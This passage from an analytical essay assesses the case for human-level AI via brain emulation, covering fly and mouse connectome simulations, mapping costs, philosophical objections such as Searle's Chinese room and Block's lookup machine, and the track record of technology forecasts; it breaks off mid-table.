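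One of Minnick and colleagues' own tests shows how little the rule depends on the brain. When they removed the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours, the fly reached none of the three sources in the arena. When they fixed the valence at 1.44 by hand, it reached all three, still without a mushroom body. They accept that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system in *The cyborg fly* (2026) and concluded that the navigation came from the hand-written rule.

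Muñoz Arias also ran both the male and the female map in simulated bodies, with fewer shortcuts. Sugar made the proboscis extend, a leg resisted when pushed, and in the male a looming disc triggered the neurons for an escape take-off. But neither fly could stand up. With six legs on the ground, they stepped a leg or two at a time and tipped over. They could walk and fly stably only with engineered controllers, which the connectome could command.

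Some of these tests bear on how exact a copy has to be. When Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections among neurons of the same type, sugar still activated the proboscis neuron about as strongly as before. But when Muñoz Arias kept the connections and shuffled their synapse counts, the neuron almost stopped firing. For this reflex, at least, a model could still work with many individual connections wrong, but not with the wrong connection strengths.

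### "Uploaded" flies and a worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026, months before these studies, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Eon said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*.

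Eon's technical account was more modest. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model to a simulated body that other researchers had published. (Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.) Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain and turned it into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom". Controllers trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. Eon's staff chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand, and described the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative". The simulation largely lacked learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

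Preserving Hope objects that a three-line script could have replaced the brain: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. The model left out the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord, which coordinate a real fly's legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network might have made the same body walk. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. That is reasonable for emulation, but it doesn't answer the objection about walking, which came from parts that nobody had copied from a nervous system.

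Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the same point by experiment. They attached the worm's connectome to the body of a fly. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching recordings of real flies. The result walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. A fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

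Brunton and colleagues call their model scientifically meaningless because all the learning took place in the added network. They think a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's. They had not tested this, so the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked them to. One reviewer noted that walking is rhythmic and that a worm's neurons produce rhythms too, so the connectome may have contributed something. A task such as navigating by sight might have been much harder to fake.

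Behaviour is evidence of a faithful copy only if an unfaithful one would be less likely to produce it. If a good copy of a fly's brain and a worm's brain with a trained link to the legs would each make the model walk realistically nine times out of ten, then seeing it walk that way is no evidence of which brain it has. The evidence is stronger when researchers train nothing, compare the real wiring with shuffled versions, and test the model in new situations. Most of the popular demonstrations do none of this. After the male map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault reports that the creator of one said it was overtrained on a single piece of music and did not work on others.

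An AI that performed at human level would be enough, even if it were not a faithful copy of a brain. But nobody can test a fly model for human-level performance, so to judge whether brain copying is on course to work for people, we need to know whether the copied parts produce the model's behaviour.

### Mice and human-sized networks

Nobody has mapped the whole brain of any mammal down to the synapses. In 2025 an American consortium published the largest detailed map of a mouse's brain, which covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The consortium also recorded tens of thousands of these neurons while the living mouse watched films, so researchers can compare wiring and activity in the same animal, which is very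 rare. A related model learned to predict how the neurons would respond to new films. However, it was trained on recordings and did not reproduce any of the mouse's behaviour.

In November 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and their Japanese colleagues reported a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and each neuron had many electrically distinct parts, so it reached the ladder's ion-channel level. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds. The team based the types of neuron on measurements from real mice, but generated the connections from statistics because no complete map of them exists. The model had no body, and nobody tested whether it could do anything a mouse does.

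The human-scale simulations copied even less of a real brain. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The group inferred the wiring from a scan of one member's brain, which was far too coarse to show single neurons, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. They compared the output with signals from brain scans. Researchers at Jülich have since reported that their software can scale on the JUPITER supercomputer to about 20 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the size of the human cortex. That network's wiring is also statistical.

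These projects are good evidence that computers will not be the main obstacle, at least for simple neurons. Even for those, memory is a tighter limit than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one advanced processor can do the arithmetic for a whole mouse brain, but the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what the processor has. The runs are weak evidence about copying a human brain, because there was no human connectome to copy. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

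### What a wiring map leaves out

Mapping brains has progressed further than recording their activity. No one has recorded the spikes of even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, usually too slowly to detect single spikes. Mapping has an advantage because researchers can keep a preserved brain under a microscope for years.

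Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can collect data from neurons about a hundred times faster than in 2008. A summary of the same research, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), gives a slower long-run growth rate of fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If all this growth went into recording more neurons at the present speed, going from a million neurons to the mouse's 70 million would take another 16 years at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one. Reaching the human brain's 86 billion would take about 42 or 70 years. Physical limits may end the trend before then, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

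They therefore suggest measuring both structure and activity in small animals, learning to predict activity from structure, and applying that method to maps of larger brains. Nobody can do this reliably yet, even in flies. Minnick and colleagues chose 15 pathways whose role in the fly is known and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven of them passed. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses onto its target. One failure was the link from the giant fibre, which triggers escape, to the motor neuron for jumping. Gap junctions join the two cells in a real fly, but the map does not include them. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection by hand.

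Other errors came from taking the map at face value. The software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases got a pair of large neurons wrong. They calm the mushroom body in a real fly but excite it in the model. More seriously, the model treated one class of synapse in the fly's smell centre as far too strong, so a smell activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. The model also takes its connection strengths from synapse counts, which are uncertain. The mushroom body's main cells have about 37 outgoing synapses each in this map, against about 200 in an earlier map of another fly, mostly because the detection software missed many.

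Learning is mostly absent from these models, and Minnick and colleagues' attempt to add it shows why a good copy of the starting state matters. They let certain synapses weaken when a simulated fly received a punishment signal along with a smell. After training, none of 20 flies approached the smell, but flies that had received the punishment without any smell avoided the smell too, so the training had not taught the flies to connect the two. The model learned properly only after the researchers reduced the overactive class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

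Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond when an animal is hungry, tired or afraid. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten features. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from all of them. Many of these details may not matter for intelligence, just as the exact partners of each neuron hardly matter for a fly's feeding, but so far researchers have tested this only on a few insect reflexes.

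### What a map costs

The falling cost of mapping brains is probably the best argument that human emulation is getting closer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. That is a 165-fold fall over the 39 years from 1986 to 2025, which means the cost halved every 5.3 years on average. At the same pace, it would take another 35 years, until around 2060, to fall from $100 to $1.

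*State of Brain Emulation 2025* instead projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require the cost to halve every nine months. The 2060 forecast continues the average pace of four decades, including long periods when hardly anyone was mapping brains, while the 2030 forecast depends on new methods that would replace the most expensive step.

Two estimates for the mouse show how much depends on that step. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that human proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project would take up to 17 years. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report with Zanichelli, gives these figures in his essay for Asimov Press and now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough. The Wellcome total is about $100 to $300 for each of the brain's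 70 million neurons, while Schons's is about $1.40.

Proofreading accounts for at least 96% of the Wellcome total. Even if software did all of it for free, imaging would still cost $3 to $4 a neuron, so Schons also needs cheaper imaging. He relies on a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections, and on protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to trace. For proofreading, he relies on a Google program called PATHFINDER, which he says can check 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so this would take 7.4 million hours, or about five years with 170 copies of the program running nonstop. That seems feasible, but nobody has yet used these methods together on a whole mouse brain.

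The historical trend is also less reliable than it looks because it combines prices for different animals. The worm's neurons were expensive partly because people traced them by hand, and because the cost of developing the method was spread over only about 300 of them. Mammals' neurons are much larger and more tangled. A mouse's brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so each neuron takes up 20 times as much space. If cost is proportional to volume, a method that maps a fly's neurons for $1 each would cost $20 for each of a mouse's, and the whole mouse brain would cost $1.4 billion instead of $70 million. A human neuron takes up 30 to 50 times as much space as a fly's, so at the same price per unit of volume a human connectome would cost $2.6 trillion to $4.3 trillion, compared with $86 billion at $1 a neuron.

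Storage needs also grow with the volume of tissue imaged. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives, though good compression could reduce this greatly. Even if a human connectome became cheap to produce, it would supply only the brain's structure.

### When a human emulation might come

Schons expects the first human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". He once found the idea absurd, but says the new mapping methods and other trends changed his mind. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade and cost a few hundred million dollars at most. A human emulation could come in "about a decade or more", but would need more than $10 billion and a coalition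 on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The summary is also an appeal to funders, so its dates may be optimistic.

Others expect a much longer wait. Preserving Hope says that much of the fly neuroscience community thought even an uploaded fly was probably decades away. Chalmers's rough timetable ran to about 2300. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his team could build a model of the human brain within ten years. His Blue Brain Project produced detailed simulations of parts of rodent brains in that time, but no model of a human brain.

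These dates are personal judgements, and the people who gave them were predicting different things. Schons means a brain in a virtual body that behaves just like the original, which is a higher standard than human-level AI requires. We can't settle the disagreement from the trend in mapping costs, because a model also needs the strengths of its connections and the rules by which they change, and nobody has a comparable trend for those. An emulated fly that learned and behaved normally in situations its builders had not prepared for would be a much better basis for a forecast.

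## Whether a copied brain would be intelligent

Chalmers's third premise is that an emulation of a human brain would be AI. Most critics of this premise accept that the emulation would behave roughly as the brain does, but deny that behaving like a person is enough to make it intelligent.

They disagree partly because a copy could have some of a person's mental properties and lack others. The copy behaves intelligently if it answers questions, solves problems and learns from mistakes as a person would. It understands if its words and thoughts are about something, so that it means hamburgers when it writes "hamburger". It is conscious if being it feels like something, as tasting coffee does. A pocket calculator gives correct sums, though hardly anyone thinks it knows what a number is or feels anything. It's much less clear whether a machine could behave like a person in every way and still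 lack understanding or consciousness.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that no program is enough for understanding. He imagines sitting in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to choose which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the characters he receives include a story and questions about it, and those he returns are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story.

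One common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But it doesn't follow that the system wouldn't understand, because a part of a person can have properties that the person lacks. A process running in Searle's head might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. He finds that absurd, and he complains with some justification that his opponents just assume the system understands.

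Our intuitions are a poor guide here because the story hides how much work is involved. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a brain as a network of simple spiking neurons takes about 10¹⁸ operations for each second of activity. A man doing one operation a second without a break would need about 32 billion years to work through that one second, more than twice the age of the universe. We should therefore hesitate to say that the process obviously wouldn't understand anything, though this doesn't show that it would.

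Searle also discusses a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to what Chalmers has in mind. He replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes. Each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies only the pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

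But the pipes do have causes and effects, since the flow in one changes the flow in the next. Searle must therefore hold that understanding depends on something below the level of the copied pattern, such as the chemistry of neurons. He compares thought to photosynthesis, and allows that some other chemistry might also produce thought. He calls this an empirical question, but he doesn't identify which features of the brain's chemistry matter or describe an experiment to find out.

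Searle does not argue that human-level AI is impossible. Asked whether a man-made machine could think, he answers "obviously, yes", provided that it has a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He also accepts that if a robot behaved like a person, we would have good reason to credit it with a mind until we learned that a program explained the behaviour. The Chinese room argument is therefore about whether a system that already behaves intelligently also understands. Searle thinks that consciousness, like understanding, depends on the brain's causal powers, but the thought experiment is not about what the man in the room feels.

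### Simulated storms

Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not get anyone wet. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

But some properties do carry over into a simulation. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives the example of a simulated computer, which really is a computer. Being wet depends on what a thing is made of, while being a computer depends on how its parts affect one another. Chalmers thinks consciousness is like being a computer in this respect, Searle thinks mental states in general are more like wetness, and the storm example doesn't show which of them is right.

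The objection that a simulation isn't the real thing has much less force against intelligent behaviour. A simulated mathematician can produce a valid proof, and a simulated chess player can beat a real opponent. A simulated farmer can't plough a real field unless someone connects the program to a tractor, but human-level AI is defined by intellectual tasks, and a computer can show most of their results on a screen.

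### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block objected to the idea that behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation that could fit in an hour and in which one side always responds sensibly. To keep the responses consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The list is finite because people can type only so many different strings of letters in an hour.

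When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. The interrogator replies, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences. It can respond sensibly to anything, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are really theirs.

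Block extends the example from conversation to behaviour in general. A robot whose senses could register only a finite number of inputs could receive only a finite number of input sequences in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a sensible action for each sequence.

Nobody could build either machine. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, which is far too few, there would be 10⁸¹ possible conversations after 27 turns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't refute Block's point, because he is asking what "intelligent" means, and a machine too big to build can still be a counterexample to a definition. But if a machine that fits in a building converses sensibly for an hour on any subject in a real test, it can't be relying on a complete list of conversations, so it must be working out at least some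 of its answers.

Like Searle, Block grants the behaviour. What his machine lacks is intelligence in an inner sense, which he describes as something like the possession of thought or reason, and which is closer to understanding than to consciousness. But this gives us little reason to doubt an emulation. Block says only that some kinds of inner processing can't produce real intelligence. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and says that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems could be intelligent too. An emulation copies the processes by which a person works out an answer. (Block does have separate doubts about whether the right organisation guarantees a mind.)

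### What measuring behaviour secures

Chalmers sets these objections aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, which he limits to a system's physical outputs. If a program built from a brain scan talks nonsense, it isn't an emulation, so its failure bears on the second premise rather than the third.

The definition keeps much of what makes human-level AI important. A machine that designs medicines or writes software will have the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing. Chalmers likewise says that machines more intelligent than people would transform the world even if they weren't truly conscious or intelligent.

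One drawback is that Block's robot would count as human-level AI. A more practical drawback is that the argument no longer supports any conclusion about whether the copy has an inner life, or what that life is like. We can't use it to decide whether the copy could suffer, whether it would be wrong to switch it off, or whether a person who had her brain copied would live on in the computer. People who use the emulation argument to show that AI is possible need a further argument to conclude that the AI would have a mind.

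### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers makes an argument of this kind about consciousness. In his thought experiment, a tiny robot attaches itself to one of your neurons, learns how the neuron responds to its inputs, and then replaces it. More robots do the same until no biological neurons are left. Each robot sends exactly the signals that its neuron would have sent, so your behaviour never changes. If anyone asks whether you are conscious, you say yes at every stage.

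If your consciousness disappeared suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or even a small part of one, would have taken you from full consciousness to none. If it faded gradually, at some stage you would, for example, see the world in black and white while describing its colours as accurately as ever and believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that you would remain fully conscious throughout.

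People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist they can still see. But they bump into furniture, whereas the person in Chalmers's example would make no detectable mistakes.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, says the argument "fails at its first hurdle" because nobody could make a perfect silicon replacement for a neuron. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons seem to fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism. Seth thinks a silicon part could match these neurons perfectly only if it had a metabolism too.

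That seems too strong if the replacement only has to send the same signals. A program could track how much waste the original neuron would have built up and fire when that neuron would have fired, without producing any waste itself. But a replacement inside a living brain also has to deal with the chemistry of neighbouring cells, which need real molecules. Gradual replacement may therefore be harder in this respect than emulating the whole brain at once, where the neighbours are simulated too.

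Chalmers acknowledges that he assumes perfect replacements are possible. His thought experiment therefore can't help to show that a copied brain would behave intelligently, because he assumes the right behaviour from the start. But the replacements don't have to be perfect for the copy to behave intelligently, since people can still reason with a slight fever, which slightly changes how their neurons work.

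### A body and a history

A living brain is always connected to a body. Each eye sends it signals along about a million nerve fibres, the spinal cord carries signals in both directions, and the blood brings hormones and sugar. An emulation with none of these connections would be like a person with no senses and no way to move. Chalmers therefore gives his copy artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in either a physical or a virtual environment.

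How good the body has to be is an engineering question, and a hard one, as shown by the fly models that tip over without hand-built controllers. But an emulation may not need a body that can do everything. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, could move little more than his left eyelid after a stroke, yet he dictated a book by blinking. Block says that paralysed people, and even brains in vats, keep the capacity to respond intelligently although they can't use it. Bauby still had a living body that fed his brain and supplied it with sights and sounds, so his case shows only that an adult can do without most movement. The builders of an emulation would have to supply what his body still provided, or a good enough imitation of it.

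Some philosophers think that the body and its surroundings are part of the mind. Campero and colleagues note that the name "enactivism" covers a family of such views. On one version, a mind depends on a continuous exchange with its environment that no computer can calculate, and on another, a mind requires a living body. Both are objections to digital consciousness, but an exchange that no computer could calculate might also affect behaviour. In that case, the builders could put the emulation in a robot that interacts with the real world instead of simulating an environment for it, but they would still have to calculate the brain's side of the exchange.

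A real body doesn't answer Searle's argument, which also covers a robot with a camera and working limbs. He imagines himself inside the robot, following rules for matching symbols. Some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

Whether a copied brain would need years of experience to become intelligent depends on which brain the builders copy. Decades of experience have shaped an adult's brain, so a good enough scan would capture its skills and memories along with its wiring. An emulated newborn would have to grow up, which would take about twenty years at normal speed. Running it faster would require a virtual world that ran equally fast.

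Another philosophical objection is that understanding requires the right history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and happened to create an exact physical duplicate of him. He argued that the duplicate would mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them. An emulation is in a better position, since its memories come from someone who did learn the words. Even if the objection applied to an emulation, it would concern only the copy's understanding, because Davidson's duplicate would behave exactly as he did.

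### Whether consciousness needs life

Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) is the main recent statement of the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Seth thinks that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't claim that consciousness requires carbon, and he thinks conscious AI would become more plausible if engineers made AI more like a brain or a living thing.

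He gives several reasons for doubting that computation is enough. We can run the same software on different computers, but a brain has no clear division between program and machine. Neurons constantly rebuild themselves, and their activity is closely tied to staying alive. Brains also work in continuous time, whereas an algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart.

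These differences are real, but showing that consciousness depends on them takes a further argument. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If a machine could have them without being alive, they would not show that consciousness requires life.

Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and says that consciousness and intelligence are plausibly independent even given the actual laws of nature. If so, his view allows for a digital emulation that does everything a person does and feels nothing. He also says that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If it is necessary, an unconscious emulation would fail at certain tasks, and its builders could discover this by testing it. Nobody has yet identified an intellectual task that requires consciousness.

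Many people who study the question think computers could be conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Respondents put the chance that anyone will ever create one at 73%, and their median estimate for one by 2050 was 50%. They thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital mind would probably come from machine learning.

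The sample was small and far from random. It included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found many of the participants through digital-minds research groups and their own professional contacts. They warn that people who think digital minds are plausible or important are probably overrepresented. People who are sure that computers can't be conscious are less likely to join such groups or to spend time forecasting when computers will become conscious.

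We would learn little about whether a copied brain would be intelligent from even a representative survey about digital minds. The survey defines a digital mind by what it can feel, so the definition includes a computer that could suffer as much as a person but couldn't add two numbers, and excludes one that did everything an average person can do but felt nothing. Respondents also treated digital minds as separate from intelligence, since 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence.

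## The argument from the pace of scientific progress

If human-level AI is possible in principle, people still need a reason to expect it this century rather than in the year 3000. A common one is that science moves fast. John Horgan, a science writer, describes a typical case in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski had written that reverse-engineering the brain was becoming "increasingly plausible", since scientists were learning more about brains and computers were growing more powerful. Set out in steps, the pace argument runs:

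1. Human-level AI is possible in principle.
2. Science has often achieved within a few decades what had seemed out of reach.
3. Science is not slowing down.
4. So human-level AI will come before long.

The weak version of the conclusion is that we shouldn't rule out human-level AI within a few decades, and the strong version is that we should expect it by some date, such as 2050. A few surprising successes are enough for the weak version, because they show that technologies can arrive that quickly. The strong version depends on how often they do, so we also have to count the ones that didn't. Horgan objected to the strong version. He allowed that artificial brains may come someday, but said neuroscientists didn't know what to include in a simulation.

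### Three famous dismissals

On 7 October 1903, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. Two days later, a New York Times editorial joked that if birds needed thousands of years to evolve useful wings, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one million to ten million years. It also made a serious point about the weight and strength of the available materials. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial was published.

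According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, Americans dismissed reports of the Wrights' flights partly because the astronomer Simon Newcomb had already argued in print that flight was impossible. In an article of 22 October 1903, Newcomb asked how a flyer held up only by its speed could ever stop without falling. Birds do this, so no law of nature prevents it.

Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History takes this wording from The Times. He was discussing bombarding atoms with protons from an accelerator, which used far more energy than it released because nearly every proton missed. He didn't doubt that the energy was there, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that people might release it before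 they had learned to live in peace.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times. By his own account, he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would multiply without a beam. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor, which initially produced about half a watt.

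The third case is Richard Woolley, who arrived in London in 1956 to become Britain's Astronomer Royal. Reporters asked him about interplanetary travel, and Time's *Science* quotes his answer: "It's utter bilge. I don't think anybody will ever put up enough money". According to a letter in Times Higher Education, Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites, and his objection was that a trip to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. People often misreport his remark as a prediction, made just before the first satellite, that space travel was impossible. He was wrong that nobody would pay for a Moon trip, but roughly right about the price. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Korean War.

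These cases support the weak conclusion well. Rutherford was right about his proton beam, but somebody found another method within days. Woolley was right about the bill, but the Cold War gave a government a reason to pay it. Someone who argues today that current methods or budgets can't produce human-level AI may be making the same mistake, because methods and budgets change. But we remember these three men because they turned out to be wrong, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often such doubts are wrong.

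### Possible but late

In 1834 the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards and choose its next step based on earlier results. Turing wrote in 1950 that Babbage had all the essential ideas. Babbage never completed it, and general-purpose computers appeared only in the 1940s. The machine may have been physically possible in Babbage's time. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished the calculating section of a simpler machine he had designed in the 1840s, using parts no more precise than his contemporaries could have made, and it worked. But Babbage had run out of government money, and few of his contemporaries saw a need for his machines.

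Fusion power is even more overdue. The Sun runs on fusion, and the hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could release large amounts of fusion energy too. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that a way to control it would be found within two decades. In 1960 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion experiment (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to the fuel (2.05 megajoules). But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion power station sells electricity yet.

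The table gives the delay for these and the famous successes.

| Device | Early reason to think it possible | First serious scheme | First working device | Years from scheme to device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered aeroplane | Birds | George Cayley's papers, 1809 | 1903 | 94 |
| Artificial satellite | Newton's laws, 1687 | Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket theory, 1903 | 1957 | 54 |
| Nuclear reactor | Energy of radioactive decay, 1903 | Szilard's chain reaction, 1933 | 1942 | 9 |
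| General-purpose computer | Babbage's plans, 1834 | The same | 1945 | 111 |
| Fusion power station | Arthur Eddington's theory of the Sun, 1920 | George Thomson and Moses Blackman's patent, 1946 | None by October 2026 | 80 so far |

The starting dates are debatable. *From Cayley's Triple Paper to Orville Wright's Telegram* begins its history of flight with Cayley, but people had been watching birds fly long before him. *Space in 150 years from fantasy through fiction to fact and function* says that space travel was fantasy until around 150 years ago, which would make the satellite's delay 80 to 90 years. Counting from Newton makes it 270 years. The reactor took 39 years if we count from when Rutherford and Frederick Soddy first estimated how much energy radioactive atoms hold.

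The delays differ enormously however we choose the dates. By the dates in the last column, the computer took twelve times as long as the reactor. If we count from Turing's 1948 report, human-level AI has taken 78 years so far, which is longer than the satellite took but shorter than the aeroplane took. These five cases show no typical delay, so we can't use them to judge whether AI is early or late.

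The usual anecdotes hide this variation because of how people collect them. Suppose experts in 1900 dismissed 100 technologies that the laws of nature allow, and 10 of those arrived within fifty years. A writer looking for embarrassing quotations would find those 10, and readers would conclude that dismissed technologies nearly always arrive soon. The writer would leave out the other 90, because doubting something that still hasn't happened isn't embarrassing. A list of notorious disappointments has the opposite bias. Even a complete list of finished inventions would make delays look too short, because it would leave out everything we are still waiting for.

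### How often technology forecasts come true

We can avoid some of this bias by checking every forecast on a list written in advance. The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It contains 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 45% of the forecasts from *The Year 2000* had come true in time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers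 and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but thinks not, because their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. They describe those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances of about 17% to 83%. They must therefore have thought the first 100 were more than 83% likely.

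The Hudson Institute's forecasts are close to a direct test of the pace argument. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, says that the institute projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and that anyone who did this in 1966 would have expected far more than happened. The one exception he makes is electronics, where the same method would have predicted too little. Albright's results show the same pattern. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were judged correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

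Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts were mostly about faster, cheaper and more widespread versions of existing machines. Their forecasts did badly where someone still had to discover how to do something at all, as with hibernation. Human-level AI could fall into either group. An optimist can fairly class it with computers, but that doesn't tell us whether it still depends on such a discovery.

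Other studies find similar hit rates. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so Wise's results don't favour sceptics either.

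Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a more recent test, in which the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction, not for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about technology, and Karnofsky counted those about events at least 30 years away. The table leaves out predictions Arb found ambiguous.

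| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
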